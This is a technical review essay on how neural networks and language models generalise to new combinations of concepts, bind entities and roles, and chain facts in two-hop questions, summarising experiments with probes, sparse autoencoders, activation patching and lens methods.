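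A conjunction-wise additive function predicted the networks' outputs on new combinations well. On the addition task, all three kinds of network gave sums too close to zero by a roughly constant proportion, and training on more combinations reduced the error. On the context task, they scored above chance when training left out fewer combinations and below chance in the version described above. The exact numbers did not match the formula, though. The theory assumes that representations don't change substantially during training, but the convolutional networks' representations did, so the theory predicts the direction of errors better than their size.

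These failures matter for interpretability because they can occur even when a network represents each concept separately. In the theory's simplest case, every concept has its own entry in the input, and a linear probe could read each one perfectly. The model can still fail on new combinations because its readout puts weight on whole combinations or on a shortcut. A researcher who finds separate directions for "red" and "triangle" therefore can't conclude that the network will handle its first red triangle correctly.

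### Networks that learn new features

Networks that learn new features are not bound by the limit on what kernel models can compute. A network with one hidden layer solved transitive equivalence when Lippl and Stachenfeld started it from very small weights, so that training changed its internal representation a great deal. Training of this kind favours solutions with few distinct features, so the network tends to use the same unit to recognise the pairs A–B and B–C, and that unit then also responds to A–C. Convolutional networks also solved the task with handwritten digits, but only if the two digits were far enough apart in the image.

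Feature learning does not make up for a bad training set, since the networks that solved transitive equivalence still relied on the context shortcut. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language models, which learn features on a far greater scale.

Another old idea is to divide the network into modules so that each might learn one part of the task. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) studied when this works in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*. Their example has eight objects, each with a size, a shape, a colour and a unique label. The network must output turns, which depend only on the three features, and a code unique to each object. It can learn the turns from the features with as few as three examples, and four randomly chosen ones are enough 91% of the time, but it needs all eight to learn them from the labels.

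Jarvis and colleagues solved the equations for how linear networks, which have no nonlinear operations such as ReLUs, learn such tasks. An undivided network always came to rely partly on the labels. Splitting the network into modules fixed this only if the split kept the features and turns completely separate from everything else. Training did not produce that split by itself, so the designer had to know the structure of the task beforehand. A convolutional network that read numbers from 0 to 999 behaved the same way.

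### More data or more combinations

Later experiments suggest that undivided networks don't need this help if they train on enough different combinations. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, generated thousands of tasks by adding together up to three of 16 matrices, each time with different weights. They gave an ordinary network a description of the task and its input, and tested it on combinations of matrices left out of training. As they increased the number of training tasks and the size of the network, its predictions on the new tasks became almost perfect, whether the description was a list of the matrices, a sentence or a few worked examples.

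They also proved that the number of neurons such a solution needs grows only in proportion to the number of matrices, while memorising every task takes exponentially more. That may be why larger networks didn't memorise the tasks. The proof shows that such a solution exists, but not that training will find it.

Every matrix had to appear somewhere in the training data, and the matrices could not split into groups that never appeared together. If A and B occur only with each other, and so do C and D, then different rules fit the training data equally well but give different results for A with C. Having a few very common matrices did no harm, but performance dropped when some were rare.

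Adding more images of the same combinations helps much less than adding more combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, to name two properties of an image, such as a digit and its colour. When each property had three values and each value appeared in only one combination, quadrupling the number of images still left accuracy 60–80% lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones. With about a quarter of all combinations in training, probes could read both properties perfectly, yet accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60–80%. It passed 90% on most datasets once training covered more than three-quarters of the combinations. By then, the hidden states were close to a sum of one vector per property.

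We would expect this pattern if separate concepts are necessary but not sufficient for generalising to new combinations. Redhardt and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that were given the list of matrices directly. The networks that failed on new tasks had lost this information by their deeper layers.

Uselis and colleagues also proved that if hidden states are exactly such sums, two combinations per value are enough to learn a classifier that labels all the others correctly. Subtracting the vector for a red circle from the vector for a red square gives the difference between a circle and a square, which is the same in every colour. But the proof relies on the sums holding for combinations the network has never seen, and making them hold is much of what training has to achieve. CLIP and DINO, large image models trained on huge datasets, met this assumption only partly.

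Image generators also need more than two. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, to draw coloured shapes. They used about 15,000 images each time, but varied the number of shapes, the number of colours and the share of combinations included in training. Accuracy rose with the number of colours that each shape appeared in:

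| Average number of colours seen with each shape | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 40% |
| 4 | 59–100% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

Most other pairs of properties also improved with coverage. Shape and number did not, mainly because the models drew objects that touched and merged. New values were harder than new combinations. Models trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with a radius of 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. The models also did not always keep properties separate. In those trained on position and size, asking for a position outside the training range reduced size accuracy from almost 100% to 8.9%, even when the requested size was within the training range.

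With three or more properties, covering most combinations soon becomes impractical, but covering every pair of values may be enough. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) describes instructions with three variable elements and a training set of 16 tasks that includes every pair. When demonstrations were limited, robots trained on these 16 tasks did better than those trained on all the tasks with fewer demonstrations of each. The kernel theory may explain this, since a model that has seen every pair has a value to add for each.

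Larger networks do not always generalise better to new combinations. In *COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual puzzles, increasing network size from one million to 25 million parameters brought no noticeable improvement. Those networks are still tiny, so the result is weak evidence about the largest models.

### New combinations that compute old functions

Sometimes a network passes a test on a new combination because that combination gives the same result as one in the training data. For example, sorting a word's letters and then taking the most frequent one gives the same result as taking the most frequent letter and then sorting. A network that has learned the first sequence can answer the second without combining the two operations in a new way.

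In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of six such operations, showing them only the final output. Accuracy on new sequences was roughly 80% when every one gave the same output as some training sequence on at least some inputs, and close to zero when none did. When the operations were random substitution tables, no two sequences did the same thing, and accuracy was exactly zero even for sequences of two operations.

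Redhardt and colleagues' networks were also trained only on final outputs, yet they succeeded. This is probably because their matrices are added together in a single step, whereas each of Pruthi and colleagues' operations needs the result of the one before. Transformers trained to write out every intermediate result were almost perfect on new sequences of the same length, but they did worse when an operation appeared in a position where it had rarely been in training.

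The effect also appeared in Llama 3 8B, an open language model, when Pruthi and colleagues trained it further to predict the output of short programs. Its accuracy on new programs rose substantially if the extra training included other programs for the same problem, but barely rose otherwise. Because real programs differ in many ways, we can't be sure that equivalence was the only cause.

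## How a hidden state holds several concepts and their roles

In Uselis and colleagues' experiments, the image networks that best handled new combinations had hidden states close to a sum of vectors, one for each property. Such sums would also explain why the word vectors for king, queen, man and woman form an analogy. Suppose that king = royal + male, queen = royal + female, man = commoner + male and woman = commoner + female. Then king − queen and man − woman both equal male − female, because "royal" cancels in the first and "commoner" in the second. Real word vectors only come close to this, because the words differ in other ways too.

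### Combining concepts or packing them together

The analogy works only if the network has separate vectors for "royal" and "male". *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares codes that have separate vectors for each concept with codes that don't, using an example from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. In the example, units that are either on or off have to represent 16 coloured shapes, made from four shapes and four colours.

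A local code for four colours and four shapes uses 16 units, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a red circle turns on "red" and "circle". A dense code needs only four units, because four on-off units have 16 possible patterns, enough to give each coloured shape its own. The dense code is an extreme case of superposition. Its patterns are arbitrary, so those for a red circle and a red square may have nothing in common.

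The type of code affects generalisation. If a later layer has learned how to respond when the "red" unit is on, what it learned also applies to the first red triangle it receives. A dense or local code has no "red" unit, so what the layer has learned about red circles doesn't help it with red triangles.

The codes also differ in what a later unit can pick out with a weighted sum. From a dense code, it can't pick out most colours or shapes. From a compositional code, it can easily pick out "red" or "triangle", but it can't respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. From a local code, it can pick out any set of objects. A probe could therefore detect red perfectly by putting weight on the four units for red things, even though the network has no separate representation of red.

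Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. Ten on-off units have 1,024 patterns. They can store ten concepts that may occur in any combination, or 1,024 items that never occur together, but not both. A network can compromise between the two because most concepts are absent most of the time, which leaves many patterns unused. For instance, it can let its colour vectors overlap and still combine each colour with a shape.

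Unlike the local code, the compositional code can't distinguish a red circle next to a blue square from a blue circle next to a red square, because both turn on "red", "blue", "circle" and "square".

### Recording who does what

Sentences pose the same problem, because a plain sum can't tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". One way out is to treat "dog as the biter" and "dog as the bitten" as two unrelated concepts with a vector each. But this is the kind of network Fodor and Pylyshyn complained about. Smolensky's tensor product representation keeps the two connected. It gives each content item, or filler, a vector f, and each position in the structure, or role, a vector r. It then multiplies each filler by its role and adds up the results:

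M = Σᵢ fᵢrᵢᵀ

The product frᵀ is a grid of numbers in which the entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of f times the b-th number of r. In the smallest possible case, dog = (1, 0), man = (0, 1), agent (the one who bites) = (1, 0) and patient (the one bitten) = (0, 1). "Bites" contributes the same to both sentences, so we can leave it out.

```
dog bites man:   dog × agent + man × patient

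                 | 1 0 |   | 0 0 |   | 1 0 |
                 | 0 0 | + | 0 1 | = | 0 1 |

man bites dog:   man × agent + dog × patient

                 | 0 0 |   | 0 1 |   | 0 1 |
                 | 1 0 | + | 0 0 | = | 1 0 |
```

The first sentence gives the identity matrix and the second gives the swap matrix, so the two are now distinct even though they use the same four vectors. Multiplying either matrix by the agent vector (1, 0) picks out its first column, which identifies who did the biting. The result is (1, 0), or dog, for the first sentence and (0, 1), or man, for the second.

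Reading out a filler in this way is called unbinding. The role vector itself works for this here because the two role vectors have length one and are perpendicular. In general, unbinding role j requires a vector u whose dot product is 1 with role j and 0 with every other role. For example, if agent were (1, 0) and patient were (1, 1), the vector for unbinding the agent would be (1, −1). Every role has such a vector exactly when no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so exact unbinding needs role vectors with at least as many numbers as there are roles.

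If fillers and roles have 64 numbers each, the matrix they make has 4,096 entries, which may be far more than a hidden state has. In that case, a network could only be using this scheme in a compressed form.

### Fitting the formula to real networks

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether hidden states have this compressed form:

h ≈ W vec(M) + b

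Here vec(M) is the matrix M written as one long list, W is a matrix that compresses the list to the size of the hidden state, and b is a constant vector. The researchers chose the fillers and roles for each input, then trained the filler and role vectors, W and b to reproduce the hidden states of a network whose weights stayed fixed.

They began with small recurrent networks that read six numbers and either copied or reversed them. The fillers were the numbers and the roles were their positions. On average, the formula accounted for 94% of the variation in the hidden states (R² = 0.94). When they replaced each hidden state with the formula's approximation and ran the rest of the network, it still produced the whole sequence correctly 99.97% of the time. One network was correct every time even though the formula missed 17% of the variation in its hidden states, so the missing part evidently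 didn't matter for the task.

They then used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", made from 77 occupations and five verbs. For three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search, R² was between 0.90 and 0.94. For the final-layer hidden state at the full stop in three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, R² was between 0.64 and 0.74. The fit may be worse because the language models weren't trained to summarise a sentence at its full stop.

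The formula also explains several interpretability methods at once.

- **Analogies.** Changing the middle number of 2 1 7 from 1 to 5 changes one filler in one role, and everything else cancels when the two hidden states are subtracted. The same change to 3 1 0 should therefore produce the same difference. In the number networks, the analogy 2 1 7 − 3 1 0 + 3 5 0 and others like it led to the right sequence 99.2% of the time, even with the three input sequences left among the possible answers.
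- **Linear probes.** A probe for the subject of a sentence can undo W, unbind the subject role and compare the result with the filler vectors. All of these steps are linear, so they collapse into one set of probe weights. For Qwen3-8B, a probe that Zhang and McCoy calculated in this way identified the subject 99.7% of the time, against 99.9% for one they trained.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** An SAE feature can measure how strongly one filler occupies one role, such as "actor" as the subject. SAEs built from the formula reproduced the hidden states with an average R² of 0.96.
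- **Activation patching.** Replacing one subject with another should shift the hidden state by W vec((f_new − f_old)rᵀ), where r is the subject role. In all three language models, patches calculated from this shift had almost exactly the same effects as ordinary patches, with correlations above 0.999.

A probe can miss information that the network uses. In one of the networks trained to reverse its input, a trained probe recovered the first number only 59% of the time, yet the network could output the whole sequence almost without error from the formula's approximation. The rest of the network isn't limited to linear operations, so it can evidently separate vectors that a linear probe confuses.

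A high R² on ordinary test sentences shows that the hidden state is close to a sum of one vector per word and role. It is weaker evidence than it may appear that a word's vectors for different roles have anything in common. The sentences contain only 82 different words, and the formula uses at least 128 numbers to represent each one, so it could fit well even if the vectors for "actor" as a subject and "actor" as an object were completely unrelated.

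Zhang and McCoy tested this more directly by fitting the formula again without any sequences that had certain numbers in certain positions, such as 7 in second place, and then applying it to sequences that did. The networks had seen these pairs in training, so the experiment tests how they represent the pairs, not whether they can handle new ones. When the formula's approximation replaced the real hidden state, the networks produced 94% of the sequences correctly, with individual networks ranging from 82% to 100%. That would be very unlikely if a number's vectors in different positions were unrelated. In the embedding models, R² fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 when the formula was applied to nouns in roles it had not been fitted on. This result is less conclusive because part of what "artist" adds to the hidden state may be the same in every role, and the formula could get that part right without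 capturing the role.

The patching result has a similar limitation. The model had to complete "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the patch replaced "linguist" with "actor". This changes both who is mentioned and who does the seeing, so the patch could work even if the model ignored the role. Swapping the subject and the object would test the role more directly.

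All the sentences also followed one template, and the researchers supplied the roles by hand. The subject was always the second word, so the results can't distinguish a grammatical role from a position. Ordinary sentences can also contain other sentences. In "the dog that the man fed bit the postman", the dog is the subject of "bit" and the object of "fed". The formula can in principle handle this by using whole structures as fillers, but these experiments didn't test that.

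### Binding by reference

A transformer has a hidden state at every token, so it doesn't have to fit a whole sentence into one. It can store "Alice" at one position and "France" at another, and mark both with the same tag to link them. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) reports evidence for such tags, called binding IDs, in the open LLaMA and Pythia models.

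Their main task used pairs of sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", followed by a question about where one of them lives. They proposed that the model adds a tag vector to each name and each country:

hidden state at the k-th name = name + tag for names in pair k

hidden state at the k-th country = country + tag for countries in pair k

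To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. Plain addition is enough here because the names and countries stay in separate hidden states.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags for the two pairs by averaging over many texts, which removes the effect of particular names and countries. They used this difference to swap the tags on the two countries in LLaMA 30B. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, because the model answered as though Alice lived in Bangkok. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. When they swapped both, the tags matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length barely changed accuracy.

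The tags don't seem to depend much on the subject matter. With three pairs, where guessing would score 33%, the model scored 88% with tags from the same task and 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, but only 47% with tags from a task about short biographies. The method worked better in larger models. In one question-answering task, however, the model bound the information in another way.

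These texts had only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 and found that models combine several ways of looking up the answer. Their experiment uses two texts that differ in carefully chosen ways:

| Place in the list | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
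| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the hidden state at the last token of the second text into the original, just before the model retrieves its answer. The model's answer then shows what that hidden state contained. If it encoded "the second item in the list", the model should answer "jam" (a positional mechanism). If it encoded "whatever goes with Ann", the model should answer "ale" (a lexical mechanism). If it pointed directly to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie" (a reflexive mechanism).

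The model uses all three mechanisms. With 20 items, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the signal for position was blurred and the model often chose a neighbouring item. The other two mechanisms were more precise and compensated for this. How much the model relied on each of them depended on word order. For example, the hidden state at "Tim" can't contain "tea" if "tea" comes later, because attention doesn't reach later words. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't search for a name stored together with "tea", and it relies more on the direct pointer.

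The pattern appeared in nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. For the smallest, Gemma 2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula that combines the three mechanisms. Its predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 is a perfect match. Using position alone gave 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating every item as equally likely, so an explanation that works perfectly on two sentences can fail badly on twenty.

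Attention seems to represent some of these signals separately. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds separate groups of directions for order and word identity in the queries and keys, and changes each independently. Training data can also affect how much a model relies on position or content. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), a model trained only on text relied mainly on position, while one also trained on images matched the content instead, even when tested on text.

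A person or thing usually has more than one property, so a tag for that person or thing isn't always enough. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, they could read from the hidden state at "Berlin" that the city belonged to the second person (Jose) and was the second kind of fact (where he lives). When they plotted the cities' hidden states along two directions, the cities formed a grid, with people along one side and kinds of fact along the other.

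The model uses this grid. Dai and colleagues gave it the example "Sean to Perm" and had it complete "Jose to". To answer "Berlin", it has to take the kind of fact from the example and the person from the question. Shifting a hidden state along the direction for kinds of fact lowered the score of the correct answer and raised the score of the answer one step along the grid. Disturbing the cities' hidden states along the grid's directions reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect. Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

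### When models bind the wrong features in images

People who glimpse a red circle and a blue square sometimes report a blue circle and a red square, an error psychologists call an illusory conjunction. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) suggests that models which process all parts of an image in parallel may make the same kind of error. Counting can fail for a related reason, since this requires the model to pick out each object separately.

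Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced such errors in Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. The model received an image of several coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one, and had to describe the remaining one. Its middle layers computed the location of the undescribed object, and later layers used that location to retrieve the object's colour and shape. The location therefore acts as a binding ID. When the researchers swapped the location signals of two objects in the later layers, the model named the other object's colour 93–99% of the time.

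The location signal was weaker when objects shared colours and shapes. On a grid of 16 objects, accuracy was 79% when the objects shared few features and 59% when they shared many. Assouel and colleagues then replaced the hidden state for the difficult images with the average hidden state from easier images where the missing object was in the same place. This raised accuracy to 70%, so the weaker location signal explains roughly half of the loss.

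The loss may be a side effect of compositional codes. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents different coloured letters. The similarities correlated at 0.93 with those expected from a compositional code and at 0.63 with those expected from a separate code for each combination. When the model searched for a green T, it attended mainly to objects that shared one feature with the target, such as green Ls and red Ts. This fits the idea that shared features cause interference, but the researchers didn't test whether reducing the overlap removed the errors.

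Listing the objects in an image before answering can help a model keep track of which features belong together. In one experiment, one version of a model learned to answer directly, while another learned to list each object's coordinates, colour and shape first. Both learned to find a single target almost perfectly, but only the listing version still worked when there were several targets, which should have made the task easier. Both were also trained to count on images with at most ten objects. On larger numbers, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0%, while the listing version continued to do well. Writing "blue" and "H" next to the same coordinates records in the text that they belong to the same object, so the model no longer has to keep all the pairs apart at once.

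*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying a model's internal signals for the order of objects corrected binding failures in natural images. It traces these signals mainly to the part of the model that processes the image, with a weaker contribution from the language model. The Qwen experiments used models of about eight billion parameters, so they don't show how often the strongest systems of late 2026 make these mistakes.

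### How roles can multiply or hide features

Methods that search for one direction per concept may struggle with all of these codes. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) describe several ways this could happen, though they call their arguments conjectural.

Suppose a layer adds information about the previous word to the hidden state of the current one. To keep the two apart, it multiplies the previous word's vector y by a matrix A, so the new hidden state is x + Ay. If v is the direction for some concept, the concept has two directions in the new state, v when it applies to the current word and Av when it applies to the previous one. An SAE would probably list them as separate features. Wattenberg and Viégas call these "echo" features. The tensor product formula has the same consequence, because for a fixed role it multiplies the filler by a matrix.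 A dictionary for Zhang and McCoy's sentences needs 159 features for 82 words, since each of the 77 nouns needs one feature as a subject and another as an object.

Echoes could also explain why the best direction for detecting a concept is sometimes a poor one for controlling the model. A probe for toxic language trained only on the hidden state at a harmless final word of each prompt would learn Av, the direction for a toxic previous word. Removing Av from every hidden state would leave v in place, and v might have more influence on what the model writes next.

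If a network binds concepts to each other instead of to a few fixed roles, the number of possible combinations grows much faster. A thousand concepts make a million ordered pairs, and each pair could have its own direction. Many pairs would be too rare for an SAE to find. It might learn features for "inspiring" and for "architecture" from ordinary text but never one for "inspiring architecture".

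Binding IDs could be even harder to find, because a tag has no meaning of its own. It only has to match one tag and differ from the others, so a network could use different tags in every text, and no label would fit them. The evidence so far suggests that tags are more consistent than that. The tags that Feng and Steinhardt averaged over many texts still worked in new ones, and Dai and colleagues found a regular grid. But Dai and colleagues already knew each city's position in the grid when they looked for it, whereas an SAE would have to discover the grid without that information.

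## Whether a model works out the intermediate step of a two-step question

Binding lets a model look up something stated in its input, such as where Bob lives. Other questions require the model to recall facts from training, sometimes two in a row. For example, a model asked for the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear* could recall that Martin Scorsese directed the film and then that he was born in 1942. This is a two-hop question, and its unstated intermediate answer, Scorsese, is called the bridge entity, or bridge.

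In symbols, x is the film, f takes a film to its director, g takes a person to their birth year, and the answer is y = g(f(x)). A stepwise model computes f(x) and applies g to the result. A direct model goes straight from x to y, which is possible if training has linked "Cape Fear" closely enough with "1942". Both give the same answer here, but they should behave differently with a new film. A stepwise model that has already learned the director's birth year only needs to learn who directed the film, while a direct model has to learn the year separately for each film.

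### The compositionality gap

A model that always worked step by step and without mistakes would answer a combined question correctly whenever it could answer both single-step questions. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues found that the GPT-3 models often failed to do so. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those for which it gets both single steps right. For example, a model that gets both steps right for 200 combined questions, but answers only 120 of the combined questions correctly, has a gap of 40%.

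Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models. They wrote 18 tasks, including film to director to birth year, park to country to capital, English word to its opposite to Spanish, and adding 100 to a number before doubling it. Each prompt gave ten worked examples, such as film titles paired with years, followed by a new title. It never mentioned directors, because Khandelwal and Pavlick did not want to push the model towards the stepwise route. On four of the tasks, with 100 questions each, the gaps were:

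| Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Increasing model size helped less and less, and the gap was no smaller at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so they could write down the director's name and then recall the birth year. Their smaller gaps are therefore weak evidence about what a network can combine internally.

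Some of the gap may arise because models fail to work out the task from ten examples, rather than because they fail to chain facts. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as model size increased, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between one and two billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. The models answered nearly all the single-fact questions correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the chains. Their wrong answers were often the intermediate one, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This suggests they completed the first step but not the second, although they may have answered "Denmark" just because the word is associated with Hamlet.

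A correct answer can also mislead, because the model may have seen the start and end of the chain together in training. The SOCRATES test, from 2024, leaves out questions where this is likely, along with those a model could guess. A typical question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, where the bridge is the year. The best models combined 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the bridge was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. So models can combine facts without these shortcuts, but how well they do so depends heavily on the bridge.

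More recent models do better on hard intermediate steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% right, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. These percentages include questions where the model did not know both facts, so they are not comparable with the gaps above. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning and had to suppress it indirectly, so there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it. Both tests use facts from pretraining. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models fail to combine two facts that researchers add by fine-tuning.

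Greenblatt's scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. Without those numbers, the scores fell to 17% and 46%. The numbers add no information about the question, but each one gives the model another position at which to compute. A researcher looking for the bridge in such a model may therefore have to search hundreds of hidden states with no obvious connection to Tesla.

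### Reading the bridge from hidden states

Accuracy alone doesn't show which of the two routes a model took, so Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge inside Llama 3 3B, using questions for which the model knew both steps. At every layer, they applied the logit lens to the hidden states from the query onwards and recorded the rank of the bridge's first token among all tokens in the vocabulary. The score was one divided by this rank, so a token ranked tenth scored 0.1. They used the highest score from any layer to measure how stepwise the computation was.

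In the task that turns "bogus" into "auténtico", the bridge is the English opposite, "authentic", which became clearly readable before the Spanish answer did. In the film task, the director's name never became readable before the birth year, even when the model got the year right. Most questions had clearly low or high scores, with 82% either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Results also differed between tasks of the same form, as in the arithmetic tasks, where whether the bridge appeared depended on whether the number to add was 10 or 100.

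Models were not much more likely to answer correctly when the bridge was readable. Across tasks, the bridge's readability accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22). When Khandelwal and Pavlick pooled all the tasks, the bridge did seem clearer in successes than in failures, but they attribute this mainly to some tasks contributing more successes than others.

They found a better predictor in the vectors that the model looks up for its input tokens and those that its output layer uses to score tokens. For each task, they used 100 examples to find a single vector t such that

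input vector of x + t ≈ output vector of y

They then measured how well the same t worked on the remaining examples. A good fit means one fixed step leads from question to answer, like the step from male to female words in word-vector analogies, and a model could take that step without working out the bridge. The better the fit, the weaker the sign of a bridge (r² = 0.65). Four other models gave similar results.

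The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the correlation suggests. It rests on 12 tasks, because Llama 3 3B answered too few questions in the other six. When Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the hidden states by another method, r² fell to 0.30. A single step may also fit well just because the answers resemble each other, as birth years do, regardless of how the model processes the film. Khandelwal and Pavlick also searched only for the first token of each bridge, so they could find a one-word opposite more easily than a director whose name begins with "Martin".

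The logit lens may reveal a fact in one prompt but not in another that depends on the same fact. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) used facts about authors that Qwen2.5-7B had learned. After "was written by", the logit lens ranked the author among the top ten tokens for 78% of the works. At the bridge position in "The person who wrote … died in", it did so for at most 0.1% in any layer from 8 to 26. The model still answered 27% of these two-hop questions correctly. Replacing the hidden state at that position in layer 8 with one produced when the model processed the author's name raised this to 39%. For some questions, then, the original state probably lacked the author in a form that later layers could use, which would make the lens's negative result correct.

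In other cases the lens is at fault. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) used a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which accounts for how a small change at a given layer changes the model's output on average. It often detects an idea several layers before the logit lens does. They gave Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model with 34 layers, words to translate into French or replace with their opposites. At the word's own position, where the model had just read it, the J-lens ranked that word about 200th in layer 4.

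The hidden state certainly contained the word, because when Zahedi and colleagues replaced the whole state with one from a prompt with a different word, the model gave the answer for the new word 80–88% of the time. Changing only the part that the J-lens associates with the word produced the new answer at most 7% of the time. Words with many meanings were the hardest to read with the lens, perhaps because it averages over many contexts and so keeps only the effects a word has in all of them.

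### Swapping the bridge

Even if the intermediate step can be read from the model, the answer might not depend on it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completes it with "Austin".

They first built a stand-in for the model that is easier to inspect. It replaces the small network in each layer with SAE-like features, 30 million in all, and reuses the attention weights from the original run. They could then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, a map of which features strengthen or weaken which others. They grouped similar features by hand. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated a group that promotes the names of capitals.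 That group and the "Texas" features together promoted "Austin".

The graph describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "Austin" features but barely affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals instead. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, the model completed the sentence with words that weren't capitals.

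They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. On the original prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said Dallas, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer. The model must have been able to find the capital of whichever state was represented.

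But the graph also contained direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use both routes for this prompt. The swap shows that the stepwise route can determine the answer, but not how much each route normally contributes. The example also doesn't show how common such routes are. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes.

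Zahedi and colleagues repeated the Dallas test on Gemma-3-4B-it. Swapping Texas for California at the position of "Dallas" in layer 21 changed the answer from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%). In a larger set of questions about cities, such swaps could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. "Texas" was also readable at the last position of the prompt, just before "Austin" replaced it, but the model did not use it there, so someone who applied a lens only at that position would find the correct intermediate step but not where the model used it.

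Patching a whole hidden state leaves another doubt, because the copied state may already contain the final answer. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) removed this doubt in Gemma-2-27B by copying between prompts that ask for different things. One prompt pairs cities with capitals and ends with a city that needs one:

Lausanne, Bern. Okinawa, Tokyo. Florence,

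The other pairs cities with telephone country codes:

Shenzhen, 86. Nantes, 33. Oshawa,

An attention layer consists of parallel units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Copying the output of just two heads in layer 24 from the second prompt into the first made the model favour "Ottawa". Since the second prompt asked for Canada's telephone code, not its capital, the copied output must have represented something closer to "Canada", which later layers turned into a capital because the first prompt asked for one.

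In one version of the experiment, the second prompt paired universities with telephone codes. With 20 examples in each prompt, the capital of the substituted country reached the top ten in at least 73% of cases and first place in over 40%. Before the patch, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. With only two examples, it reached the top thousand in roughly 70% of cases. The two heads already distinguished countries to some extent in these short prompts, but this had little effect on the answer. So the same model can represent the bridge but hardly use it, or rely on it heavily, depending on how many examples come before the question. Gemma-2-2B, which was much less accurate, had a weaker and noisier version of the mechanism.

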